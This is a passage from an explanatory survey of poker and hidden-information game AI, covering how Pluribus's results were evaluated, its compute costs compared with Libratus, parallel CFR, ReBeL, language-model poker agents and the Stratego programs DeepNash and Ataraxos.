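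Kim and Sandholm also show how someone could misuse the correction. AIVAT is unbiased only if the value estimates do not depend on the hands being scored. When they chose the estimates after seeing the Pluribus hands, they could make every player at the table appear to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They could also produce apparent proof that the same player had both won and lost. They conclude that evaluators must fix the estimates beforehand, but they know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule and say that the 2019 results were correct.

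Sandholm co-wrote both papers, so this check is not independent. Outsiders cannot easily do an independent one, because the published hand records omit Pluribus's action probabilities. Kim and Sandholm's estimates from the records alone ranged from −98 to −22 mbb/game, with standard errors of 75 to 99. These are compatible with a win of 48 mbb/game but don't support it.

Kim and Sandholm also found that their method needed 43% fewer hands when it gave less weight to hands with uncertain estimates. Without the weighting, however, the method was noisier than the uncorrected results, so the saving compared with those results was about 27%.

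### One professional and five copies of Pluribus

In the other experiment, one person played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands from home. Each received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000. The copies could not team up against the human, because they all played a fixed strategy and had no information about who their opponents were.

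This format also let the researchers remove some more of the luck. They replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. Six identical copies must break even on average, so the subtraction favoured neither side.

| Player | Loss (mbb/game) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Darren Elias | 40 | 22 |
| Chris Ferguson | 25 | 20 |
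| Both together | 32 | 15 |
| Linus Loeliger | 5 | 10 |

The combined result for Elias and Ferguson has a one-sided p-value of 0.014. Loeliger finished his hands too late for the paper, and Facebook AI published his result in its announcement. The three players lost an average of 23 mbb/game. Including Loeliger lowers the average loss, but if the results are independent, the standard error is about 10 mbb/game, so it is about as certain as before that Pluribus was ahead.

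Together, the results from the two formats are stronger evidence than either result alone. When the two published results are weighted equally, the probability of doing as well by luck alone is about 0.002, so Pluribus is unlikely to have been only as good as these professionals on average.

### Was it superhuman?

Facebook AI describes superhuman performance as beating human opponents, including elite professionals, in the long run. In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown said that Pluribus "was making a lot of money" against people and that he would certainly call this superhuman. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved, called it "certainly a notable milestone".

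The results do not show that Pluribus was better than the best human players. Many people consider Loeliger the best in the world at this form of poker, and his result could mean that he was slightly better than Pluribus or somewhat worse. Pluribus's win in the five-human experiment shows only that it did better than the group as a whole. Six of the 13 professionals finished ahead after a simpler correction for luck, but the standard errors, from 86 to 515 mbb/game, are too large to tell which of them, if any, were better than Pluribus.

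It is also uncertain whether people could have learned to beat Pluribus. It never changed its strategy to respond to its opponents, so any weakness would have remained for them to find. Brown and Sandholm reply that its performance was steady over the 12 days, which suggests that nobody found one. Facebook AI says the professionals had "ample time" to search for weaknesses and adapt. In replies that gwern collected in the forum thread *Pluribus*, Brown added that the professionals he had talked to did not expect to find any with more time.

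The steady results can rule out only a large decline in Pluribus's win rate. If the standard error is 25 mbb/game for all 10,000 hands, it is about 35 for each half and 50 for the difference between the halves. The win rate could therefore have fallen by nearly 100 mbb/game, twice its average, without the drop being statistically significant.

The conditions also made it hard for opponents to find weaknesses in Pluribus. Libratus's four opponents played 30,000 hands each and studied the program together every evening. The most active of Pluribus's 13 opponents played 9,121 hands, and five of them played fewer than 2,000. The researchers asked them not to tell anyone about the experiment while it was running, so they had little chance to discuss the program's play with each other.

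People did find weaknesses in an earlier version. Elias played against it in the spring of 2019 and said that "you could find holes in the way it played", including too much bluffing, according to a *New York Times* story reprinted by the Las Vegas Sun. The researchers changed the program and retrained it after suggestions from him and other players. Elias later said that he could no longer find any holes. (A commenter in gwern's thread reported that another participant still thought it had some, but this is second-hand and gives no details.)

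Brown and Sandholm note that programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players at first, but that people learned to beat them with more experience. They suggest this happened because the programs' methods do not guarantee an equilibrium. Pluribus's methods have no such guarantee with six players either, so the same could have happened to it. In an interview with Imbue (2023), Brown said one lesson of the poker work was that people are very good at finding exploits, and that a developer cannot assume they will keep playing the same way.

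A program built to find weaknesses could have tested Pluribus more thoroughly than the professionals did. In two-player programs, local best response found enormous weaknesses that ordinary matches had missed. Brown and Sandholm published no such test of Pluribus, and they kept its code private because it could harm online poker. Others could build a similar program from the pseudocode they released, but the original might not share the copy's weaknesses.

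"Superhuman" therefore reasonably describes Pluribus's average results against these professionals. The evidence is much weaker if the word means that nobody could beat it, even after months of practice.

### Cheaper ways to measure strength

By 2019, testing a poker program could be harder than training it. Brown said in the replies gwern collected that training Pluribus was very cheap, but that telling whether one version was better than another took a very long time. Part of the difficulty is deciding when to stop testing, because researchers who fix the number of hands in advance may play long after the result is clear or stop too early to learn anything.

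Checking the result after every hand and stopping as soon as it looks significant is not statistically valid. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated 2,000 matches with no real difference between the players. Checking an ordinary 95% interval after each hand, from the 30th to the 5,000th, would have wrongly shown a significant difference in 61% of them.

Their method combines AIVAT with confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every time during the match, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one time chosen in advance. The evaluator can therefore stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. The value estimates can improve during the match, but only by using data from hands before the one being scored. This restriction also prevents the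 kind of misuse that Kim and Sandholm described.

AIVAT was tested on 71,439 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em played by 15 configurations of language-model agents, which cost between 7 and 30 cents per hand to run. It reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Estimating an agent's win rate to within one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times fewer hands with AIVAT than without it.

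One big blind per hand is 1,000 mbb/game, though, about 20 times Pluribus's margin over the professionals. Measuring the typical agent's win rate to within 500 mbb/game took 57 hands. Ten times the precision takes roughly a hundred times as many hands, so measuring a win rate to within 50 mbb/game would take very roughly 6,000.

The 74-fold saving also comes from a version whose guarantee holds only for very long matches. In the simulation with no real difference, it still gave a false result in 10.4% of matches within 5,000 hands, about twice the intended rate. A stricter version is exact for matches of any length, but only if the evaluator can prove a limit $B$ on how large a corrected result can be. After $t$ hands, its margin of error at the 95% level cannot be smaller than

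$$\frac{4B\ln 40}{t}.$$

With stacks of 200 big blinds and $B=200$, this version needs at least 2,951 hands to get within one big blind, no matter how little luck remains. In the tests, AIVAT reduced the number of hands it needed by a factor of only 1.37. Even that figure is not a proper guarantee, because a corrected result can be larger than the stack, and Li and colleagues have not proven a limit for it in hold'em.

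## How much cheaper than Libratus was Pluribus, counted like for like?

The closest comparison is between the two blueprints, the strategies that the programs computed before play. Libratus's took about 6 million core hours and Pluribus's took 12,400, a ratio of about 480. Larger ratios compare Pluribus's blueprint with Libratus figures that also cover other work:

| What the Libratus figure covers | Core hours | Ratio to Pluribus's 12,400 |
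|---|---|---|
| Everything, including experiments | 25 million | 2,000 |
| The usual press figure | 15 million | 1,200 |
| Everything except experiments | 12 million | 970 |
| Blueprint and overnight repairs | 9 million | 730 |
| Blueprint | 6 million | 480 |
| Blueprint, if half of those core hours were idle | 3 million | 240 |

The press figure of 15 million core hours appears in Carnegie Mellon University's announcement and in *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six*, the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's account of the project. Experiments probably used most of those hours.

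The last row adjusts for the half of each node's cores that Libratus left idle while computing its blueprint. The reported core hours probably include those idle cores. If so, 480 is the better ratio for comparing cost, because renting a node means paying for all its cores, and 240 is better for comparing the computation done. At the cloud price that Brown and Sandholm used for Pluribus, Libratus's blueprint would have cost about $70,000, compared with $144 for Pluribus's.

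Even the two blueprint figures don't cover quite the same work. Brown and Sandholm's 6 million core hours for Libratus include building the abstraction, a simplified version of the game. Pluribus's 12,400 core hours almost exactly match eight days on 64 cores, so they probably cover only the training run and not the sorting of hands into groups.

Neither the Pluribus paper nor its supplement reports how much computation the experiments took, so nobody can work out a ratio of totals from them. The researchers must have run some experiments, because people played against earlier versions and the program was retrained afterwards. But each trial would have taken far less computation than one for Libratus. The 13 million core hours that Libratus's experiments took would be enough to compute about 1,000 complete Pluribus blueprints, and 100 trial blueprints would have taken only 1.2 million core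 hours.

### Computation during play

Libratus used 50 nodes, or 1,400 cores, for each game. Pluribus used one node with 28 cores, a fiftieth as many. It isn't clear whether Libratus left half of its cores idle during play too, in which case Pluribus used a twenty-fifth as many.

The ratio per hand is similar. Libratus's search took about 25 core hours per hand on average. Brown and Sandholm report that the professionals facing Pluribus played about 180 hands an hour across four tables, or one every 80 seconds at each table. If every table had its own 28-core node, Pluribus used about 0.6 core hours per hand, a fortieth of Libratus's figure. Both figures probably include a lot of idle time while people decided how to act.

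At that rate, Pluribus would need about 75,000 core hours to play 120,000 hands, the length of Libratus's match. That is six times as many as its blueprint took, and adding the blueprint brings the total to 87,000. Libratus used 12 million core hours for its blueprint, search and overnight repairs, about 140 times as many. The ratio for a whole match is smaller than the ratio for the blueprints alone because Pluribus did more of its computing during play.

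### What Brown and Sandholm credit

Brown and Sandholm estimate how much each of their main changes saved:

| Change | Estimated saving | What it reduces | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the search early | At least 100,000-fold | Computation and memory for search | Searching to the end of a six-player hand |
| Linear weighting | About 3-fold | Training time | The same algorithm without it |
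| Changes to pruning | About 2-fold | Training time | Libratus's pruning |
| Searching without a safety guarantee | About 4-fold | Search time | Safe search with six players |
| Setting aside memory only when needed | More than 2-fold | Training memory | Setting it all aside at the start |

The researchers judged that testing each change separately would take too much computation. Even without human opponents, a test would have needed many hands. In the experiment with five professionals, 10,000 hands gave a standard error of 25 mbb/game. Reducing that to 5 would take 250,000 hands. At Pluribus's usual 20 seconds per hand, this would take one node 58 days and use about 39,000 core hours, three times as many as the blueprint. The correction for luck works better when every player is a program, so a test would need fewer hands than this, but the researchers would have to repeat it for every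 change.

### Why the estimates don't multiply

Multiplying the four savings in computation gives 2.4 million, about 5,000 times the ratio between the blueprints. The main reason for the mismatch is that the largest estimate compares Pluribus's search with a six-player search to the end of the hand, which nobody has tried, rather than with Libratus's search. If that factor is 100,000, the six-player search would need 2.8 million cores to finish as quickly as Pluribus did on 28. Libratus didn't need such a search, because it had one opponent and normally started searching only on the third betting round.

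The fourfold reduction in computation from dropping the safety guarantee also depends on the six-player game, in which players fold most hands immediately. The reduction applies to search rather than training.

Only linear weighting and the pruning changes made the blueprint's training faster. If their effects multiply, they account for a factor of six. The remaining difference between the two blueprints is a factor of about 80, or 40 if half of Libratus's core hours were idle.

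Much of the rest probably comes from the size of the blueprint. Libratus's abstraction had about $10^{12}$ decision points. Pluribus encountered 414 million betting sequences in training and had about 200 groups of hands for each, which makes at most 83 billion decision points. Libratus's blueprint was therefore at least 12 times as large. In the 2007 experiments that introduced CFR, the number of sampled passes needed grew in proportion to the size of the game. If the same was true here, size explains another factor of 12:

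$$\frac{480}{3\times2\times12}\approx7.$$

The remaining factor is 7, or a little over 3 if half of Libratus's core hours were idle. This calculation is very rough, because the $10^{12}$ is rounded and the researchers may have stopped the two runs at different levels of accuracy. But it suggests that faster training contributed less to the reduction than the smaller blueprint did.

A blueprint that small would not have been good enough without search. Stopping the search before the end of the game, as Modicum had done in the two-player game, let Pluribus search from the second round on, so only the first round of its blueprint had to be detailed. This reduced the computation needed for the blueprint indirectly, and the 100,000-fold estimate doesn't measure that reduction.

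### What else differed

No program has played both Libratus's game and Pluribus's, so there is no common measure of strength. The ratio of 480 compares the computation used by two programs that beat professionals at different games, so it doesn't show how much less computation the newer methods would need to play two-player poker as well as Libratus did. The memory of the machine that played the matches limited the size of Pluribus's blueprint, so the 12,400 core hours were partly a choice about how much computation to use.

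Pluribus needed less computation than Libratus even though it played with six players instead of two, and a six-player game is much larger than a two-player game with the same rules. A direct comparison therefore understates the reduction. The difference in stacks has the opposite effect, because Pluribus's players started with 100 big blinds and Libratus's with 200, and larger stacks also make the game larger. This effect is probably smaller. When a player bets the size of the pot and one opponent calls, the pot triples, so doubling the stacks leaves room for less than one more such bet.

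Pluribus also benefited from earlier work that its core hours don't include. In the disclosures at the end of their paper, Brown and Sandholm say that existing game-solving code from Sandholm's laboratory makes up the bulk of the program. PSC says that the pair "essentially started over". These accounts are compatible if the design was new and most of the code was old, but the researchers didn't have to repeat the computation used to develop and test that code.

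Pluribus's developers also picked its raise sizes by hand from those that earlier versions had used often, and the 12,400 core hours exclude the computation for those versions. Libratus's 6 million core hours, by contrast, may include the optimization that chose some of its bet sizes.

### Algorithms, programming and hardware

A program can need less computing time because its algorithm requires fewer operations, because its code carries out the same operations more efficiently, or because the hardware is faster. Hardware explains little of the difference in computing time between Libratus and Pluribus. Both ran on the Bridges supercomputer, and during matches they used the same kind of node, with 28 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory.

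Linear weighting improved the algorithm, and the pruning changes were partly programming improvements. Libratus made a separate random choice about whether to skip each bad action, while Pluribus made one choice for a whole pass, which took fewer random numbers. Another programming improvement was to store regrets as four-byte integers instead of eight-byte numbers, which halved the memory needed for them.

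Pluribus's smaller blueprint also fit in the memory of one machine. Libratus's training was spread over 196 nodes with a total of 25 terabytes of memory, and the nodes had to exchange results over a network. Some of Libratus's core hours may have been spent waiting for other nodes, but Brown and Sandholm don't say how many.

### Running CFR in parallel

Since 2019, researchers have also made CFR itself run faster by doing more of each pass at the same time. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) moved the algorithm to a graphics processor, which does thousands of simple calculations at once. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) divided the search during play among several processor cores and used a graphics processor to estimate the values where the search stops. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) later reported a much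 faster graphics-processor version.

| Program | Compared with | Games | Hardware | Speed per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Sandholm | OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's game library, in C++ | Seven small games | Desktop graphics card against desktop processor | From 360 times slower to 4,100 times faster |
| Li and Huang, real-time search | The same program on one core | Two-player no-limit hold'em | Five cores and a graphics processor in one desktop device | 2.3 times faster before the flop, 3.3 to 3.4 times after |
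| Li and Huang, GPU-CFR | Kim and Sandholm's program | Eight games, including two simplified hold'em positions | The same data-center graphics processor (an A100) | 30 to 80 times faster |

None of these programs changes CFR's rule for updating its strategy, so they need as many passes as before. They could still save computation by doing less work in each pass, but they mostly save waiting time.

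Kim and Sandholm's method shows why. A program can update every position at one level of the game tree at the same time, but it has to finish one level before starting the next. They store the connections between levels as tables of numbers. Multiplying the players' probabilities by one of these tables moves them all down a level in one step, and similar multiplications carry the payoffs back up. They prove that the total work per pass is proportional to the number of nodes $N$ in the players' decision trees, as it was without parallel processing. The longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other grows only in proportion to

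$$k\log B,$$

where $k$ is the number of levels and $B$ is the largest number of branches at any node. With a million nodes, 20 levels and four branches, the chain is about 40 steps long, ignoring constant factors. On average, 25,000 operations could then run at once, but there would still be a million of them.

Kim and Sandholm's largest gain was on a version of the game Battleship with 52 million positions. OpenSpiel took 89.6 seconds per pass and the graphics card took 0.022 seconds, which is about 4,100 times faster. Their version without parallel processing took 19.6 seconds. So organizing the calculation more efficiently made it about 4.6 times faster, and running it on a card with 16,384 small cores made it another 890 times faster. They acknowledge that comparing a graphics card with an ordinary processor may not be entirely fair. In Kuhn poker, the card was 360 times slower than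 OpenSpiel because starting each calculation on it took longer than the calculation itself.

The real-time search program uses more core time on five cores than on one. On the flop, a pass took 181 milliseconds on one core and 54 on five, so total core time rose by about half, to about 270 core milliseconds. The extra core time is worthwhile during a match, when the program has only a few seconds to act. In five seconds, it could complete about 100 passes through a search with over a billion possible situations.

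### Where the 80-fold gain comes from

GPU-CFR relies on the fact that only the numbers change from one pass to the next. It goes through the game once to make fixed lists of which numbers to combine. It also calculates the card probabilities in advance instead of multiplying them again on every pass. The graphics processor then records the whole sequence of operations and repeats it with a single command. On a hold'em position from the turn, the third betting round, recording the sequence raised the share of time the processor was busy from about a third to 94%.

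The 80-fold figure comes from Kuhn poker, the smallest of the eight games. In that game, LiteEFG, a C++ program running on one processor core, was 14 times faster than GPU-CFR. GPU-CFR's median gain over Kim and Sandholm's program was 44-fold, and its gain on the turn position was 30-fold. Li and Huang also tested a position generated by Libratus, which included every possible hand and had 36 million states. Kim and Sandholm's program was slightly faster there, taking 11.8 seconds for 1,000 passes, while GPU-CFR took 13.9. It is therefore far from certain that GPU-CFR would be faster in full-size poker searches.

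Much of the gain in the eight games came from programming. On eight processor threads, with no graphics processor at all, Li and Huang's program was still 2 to 51 times faster than Kim and Sandholm's on the A100. To see how much work it saved, it helps to compare it with LiteEFG on the same measure, the time per pass multiplied by the number of threads:

| Game | LiteEFG, one thread (ms) | GPU-CFR's code, eight threads (ms) | Thread time, eight threads (ms) | Saving in thread time |
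|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel | 3.4 | 0.77 | 6.1 | None (1.8 times as much) |
| Hold'em, turn | 102 | 5.4 | 43 | 2.4-fold |
| Liar's dice | 103 | 4.4 | 35 | 2.9-fold |
| Battleship | 81 | 3.1 | 25 | 3.2-fold |

On the turn position, the wait fell 19-fold but the thread time only 2.4-fold. Moving the same code to a graphics processor cut the wait by another factor of 13.5. Core hours can't measure that second speedup, because a graphics processor core does much less than an ordinary one. Comparing the two machines' cost or electricity use would be fairer, but Li and Huang report only times and memory.

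These methods would be more useful for search during play than for computing a blueprint like Pluribus's. Both graphics-processor programs make full passes through the game, while Pluribus's training sampled hands and skipped bad actions. Kim and Sandholm leave such pruning for future work and say that their method does not necessarily make larger games solvable. Li and Huang are more optimistic and write that one graphics processor can now run jobs that once needed a cluster of computers. But their program needs about 570 bytes for each position in the game tree, so an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory would hold about 140 million positions. Pluribus had three times that many betting sequences before counting any cards.

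## Do neural-network programs and other hidden-information games show similar savings?

Pluribus's blueprint stored its strategy in a table, which limited it to about 200 groups of hands in each round after the first. A neural network calculates its output from the cards and the bets instead of looking it up in a table, so nobody has to group hands in advance.

Deep CFR, which Noam Brown, Adam Lerer, Sam Gross and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2019, applies this idea to CFR. The program plays sampled hands and records the regret for each action it tries. It then trains a network on those records to predict regrets, including at decisions it has never visited. Regret matching turns the predictions into the strategy for the next pass. A second network learns the average strategy.

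Using neural networks saves memory and expert work, but it adds training runs and prediction errors. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *PT-DCFR* that Deep CFR is sensitive to its settings, which are inefficient to tune by hand. Most neural versions also approximate the original, slower form of CFR. *Deep Predictive Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) adds the discounting and resetting of regrets that had already sped up the table-based versions, and reports faster convergence than comparable neural methods.

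### ReBeL: treating beliefs as the position

ReBeL, a program from Facebook AI Research, combines a value network with search, as DeepStack did, but trains the network on its own play. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an imaginary referee. Each player gets one of 52 cards, but only the referee can see them. On each turn, a player announces how often they would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the announced probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that each player holds each card.

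This game is strategically identical to the ordinary one if the players know each other's strategies. But it has no private information, because the position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Brown and colleagues call this position a public belief state. In hold'em it includes 2,652 probabilities, because each player may hold any of 1,326 pairs of cards.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses three-card Kuhn poker to explain that the network needs these probabilities because the public actions alone don't determine what a position is worth. In one equilibrium, player 1 always opens with a check, so the check reveals nothing, and the position after it is worth −0.06 chips to player 1. In another equilibrium, player 1 always bets the king and bets the jack a third of the time. After a check, player 1 has the jack 40% of the time and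 the queen 60%, and the position is worth −0.6 chips.

ReBeL trains itself as follows:

1. Starting from the current beliefs, it builds the game up to the end of the betting round.
2. It solves this small game with CFR. On every pass, the value network estimates what each hand is worth at the end of the round, given the beliefs that the current strategies would produce.
3. It saves the resulting values of the hands at the start of the round as a training example for the network.
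4. It picks one of the CFR passes at random and plays to the end of the round with the strategies from that pass. One player takes a random action a quarter of the time, so that the network also learns about unusual positions.
5. It repeats the process from the new beliefs until the hand ends.

On the last round, the search reaches the end of the hand, so the values come from real payoffs. The network learns these values first, then uses them to learn the values for earlier rounds. A second network provides a starting strategy for each search, so CFR needs fewer iterations.

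Picking a random pass also makes the search safe in theory. In rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes for scissors, suppose a search finds that player 1 should choose rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%. If player 2 takes those numbers as exact, the best reply is always paper, and an opponent who expects this can always play scissors. If player 2 instead uses the beliefs from a random pass, the reply varies, and Brown and colleagues prove that it comes close to the equilibrium on average. ReBeL therefore doesn't need the fixed payments of earlier safe methods. (For speed, the hold'em program used a modified form of CFR that has no such proof.)

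### What ReBeL cost and what it removed

For full hold'em, ReBeL generated its training examples on 720 graphics processors across 90 machines. NVIDIA, which made the machines, reports 1,750 rounds of training with 2.56 million examples each. That comes to about 4.5 billion examples, many of them repeats, compared with 21 million for DeepStack's networks.

These figures don't include how long the machines ran, so they don't give the total computation. Each machine also had 40 ordinary processor cores, which ReBeL used to run CFR. Running all 90 machines for one day would use 86,400 core hours, seven times what Pluribus's blueprint took, plus 17,280 hours on graphics processors. Unless the run took only a few hours, ReBeL used much more computation before play than Pluribus did.

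Much of this replaced expert knowledge. ReBeL did not group hands, even those that differ only in suit. DeepStack's developers had designed a procedure for generating realistic beliefs, while ReBeL got its beliefs from self-play. In a simplified hold'em game that started on the third round, a network trained on purely random beliefs learned nothing useful. Brown and colleagues compare such training to learning Go by placing stones at random.

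ReBeL also omitted shortcuts that would have saved computation. Earlier programs searched from the third round to the end of the hand, but ReBeL always stopped at the end of the current round. Its network therefore had to learn values at six stages of the hand, compared with three for DeepStack, and errors could build up from one stage to the next. Its main remaining expert input was a short list of bet sizes, with at most nine actions per decision.

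The extra computation also made the program more flexible. Stacks varied from 5,000 to 25,000 chips during training, so one network can play many versions of the game. A program with a blueprint would need a new blueprint for each stack size.

The results are in mbb/game, with standard errors:

| Opponent | ReBeL won | Earlier programs won |
|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | 45 ± 5 | Modicum: 11 ± 5 |
| Baby Tartanian8 | 9 ± 4 | Libratus: 63 ± 14; Modicum: 6 ± 3 |
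| Local best response | 881 ± 94 | DeepStack: 383 ± 112 |
| Dong Kim | 165 ± 69 | Libratus: 29 ± 78 |

Kim, who had done best of Libratus's four opponents, played 7,500 hands against ReBeL. The 95% interval for ReBeL's win runs from about 30 to 300, so ReBeL was very probably better than Kim, though by an uncertain margin. ReBeL took less than two seconds per hand.

ReBeL compares less favorably with Modicum, whose blueprint took 700 core hours and which did about as well against Baby Tartanian8. ReBeL did clearly better against Slumbot. In small versions of liar's dice, where CFR can cover the whole game, ReBeL's strategies were up to 8 to 15 times as exploitable as CFR's after the same number of passes. So ReBeL made poker programs more general, but it is not an example of them needing less computation.

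### More generality, and a claim of 250-fold acceleration

Student of Games, which Martin Schmid and colleagues published in 2023, plays chess, Go, poker and the detective board game Scotland Yard with one algorithm. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), which adapts that algorithm to competitive Pokémon battles, describes it as a combination of CFR over public belief states, a value network used where the search stops, and a search that grows step by step until it has used its computing budget. Growing the search lets the program look deeper along promising lines, as chess programs do.

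In chess and Go both players see the whole position, so the list of beliefs shrinks to a single position and CFR's extra calculations serve little purpose. Student of Games beat Slumbot at poker, but it was weaker at chess and Go than AlphaZero, a program for games without hidden information. The method can also need more data in new games. *PokaiTrainer* says that Pokémon requires far more data than poker or Go for the same amount of search, because both sides act at once and each turn has many possible random outcomes.

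In 2026 Boning Li and Longbo Huang reported a faster way to train the kind of network ReBeL uses, in *TurboReBeL: 250× accelerated belief learning for large imperfect-information extensive-form games*. They used the same method to train the value network in their real-time search program.

The title gives neither the baseline nor the strength of the resulting program. A 250-fold saving on ReBeL's original run would reduce the work of 720 graphics processors to that of about three. But researchers often compare new methods with smaller copies. The copy of ReBeL that Li and colleagues built for work on learned bet sizes generated 60 million training samples and beat Slumbot by only 18 mbb/game. A 250-fold saving on a copy like that would be a real improvement in training, but it would not show that a program as strong as ReBeL could be trained with 250 times less computation.

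Networks can also reduce computation during play. Li and Huang's search program uses several networks to estimate the highest and lowest plausible value of each action, then removes any action whose highest value is below another action's lowest. They had earlier reported that removing actions this way made solving up to 100 times faster.

### Language models at poker

Language models play poker badly without help, even though they can explain its strategy. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven on a board with two fours but described its hand as king-queen with no pair.

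*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) combined language models with written advice from experienced players. Ordinary code first classifies the situation by 23 types of hand and about 60 patterns of earlier betting, then selects the relevant advice and works out which actions are reasonable. Each hand has a budget for betting and another for calling, which earlier bets use up. For example, a player with a pair of the highest board card can usually bet on two rounds or call on three. The language model then chooses among the reasonable actions.

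The researchers tested this in April and May 2026 on GTO Wizard's benchmark, with at least 5,000 two-player hands for each version. The results are in mbb/game, with standard errors:

| Model | Simple prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| No language model | | −132 ± 19 |

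In the last row, the program always took the first action on its list of reasonable ones. This did at least as well as any of the three models with a simple prompt. GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill did better than the rules alone by 75 mbb/game, about 2.6 standard errors, so the experiment shows that at least this model added something to the rules. The differences for the two Claude models could be due to chance.

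All three models with PokerSkill lost less to GTO Wizard than Slumbot did, which had lost 194 mbb/game. This suggests they were stronger than Slumbot, but they did not play it, and a program that loses less to GTO Wizard could still lose to Slumbot. They also played no people, so "expert-level" in the title is based on comparisons between programs.

PokerSkill drew on earlier solver computation through both its language models and its expert advice. The models had already learned from poker books, forum discussions and solver output. The experts who wrote the advice had studied solvers too, and wrote tables giving how often to play each starting hand in 12 situations before the flop. Li and colleagues describe the method as free of training and solvers, and contrast it with systems that took "millions of core-hours", but their description is true only of the work done specifically for PokerSkill.

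It is hard to say how much of a language model's training computation to count toward poker. Companies train these models for many purposes, so counting all of it would be wrong, but counting none of it would understate how much computation the method needs.

The cost of playing is easier to compare. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per hand and the Claude models about 7 cents. Pluribus needed about 20 seconds per hand on 28 cores, or about 0.2 cents at the cloud price Brown and Sandholm used. The 5,000 hands with GPT-5.5 cost about $1,500, ten times the estimated cost of Pluribus's blueprint.

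The contrast with millions of core hours is also out of date. It fits DeepStack and Libratus, for which the researchers give the usual figure of 15 million core hours. But Modicum, whose blueprint took far less computation, beat Slumbot in 2018. PokerSkill saves the work of building a specialized poker program, since anyone with access to a language model can use it.

### Stratego: a stronger program for far less

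Stratego is a better test of whether large savings occur outside poker because two programs have played it. Each player arranges 40 pieces, which stay hidden until they fight, and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Stratego has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, too many for a program to list a probability for each one, the way ReBeL does for 1,326 poker hands.

DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) learned Stratego through self-play and used essentially no search. In 2025 Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, introduced Ataraxos, which was both stronger and much cheaper to train:

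| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's TPU processors | 16 H100 graphics processors |
| Training time | 2 to 3 months | 1 week, plus 4 days on 4 processors for the belief network |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | 50 billion |

Ataraxos shifts probability towards moves that did better than expected. With hidden information, simple versions of this method can keep cycling through the same strategies, like the swings between bluffing and calling in the first passes of Kuhn poker. CFR handles the swings by averaging all its strategies, whereas Ataraxos adds a penalty that pulls its strategy towards random play. The penalty and the size of the updates start large and shrink during training, which damps the swings without slowing early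 progress too much.

During play, Ataraxos searches before every move:

1. A belief network generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each move under consideration, the program plays the game forward for up to 40 moves, using its own strategy for both sides.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the final positions.
4. It shifts its strategy for this one decision towards the better moves, and picks a move at random from the result.

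This took about 1.3 seconds per move on one graphics processor. Search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the version without search. The last step includes a penalty for moving too far from the trained strategy. Without this penalty, the rating fell to 1,733 because the search exploited peculiarities of its own network that other opponents did not share, a risk similar to that of unsafe search in poker.

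Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt, and he had time between games to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, but Sokota and colleagues say most strong players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, including one to Niemeijer. It never played Ataraxos, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer worked. But the results against Niemeijer and other leading players are good evidence that Ataraxos was stronger.

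The prices imply that the cost fell by a factor of roughly 375 to 560. Sokota and colleagues put the factor at about 500 for the main training run. Most of the saving seems to come from learning more from each example, since Ataraxos used 100 to 200 times fewer training examples. If cost is proportional to the number of examples, faster code, better hardware and any difference in the work per example account for only the remaining factor of about 2.5 to 5.

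Ataraxos trained only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected. This simple change made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and helped the program learn more from the same number of games.

The team behind the cheaper program made this estimate, using a training time for DeepNash that one of its developers recalled from memory. Part of the saving in dollars comes from hardware, because the H100 is a much newer processor than DeepNash's. Like Pluribus's 12,400 core hours, the figures cover the final training runs and leave out earlier experiments. The saving would still be more than a hundredfold if DeepNash had cost only a third of the lower estimate. Unlike the ratio between Libratus and Pluribus, this ratio is between programs for the same game, and the cheaper program was stronger.

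Sokota and colleagues used the same approach for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In the two-player version, they beat the previous best result with about a hundredth of the computation. The program averaged 24.65 points out of a possible 25.

### Fog of War chess

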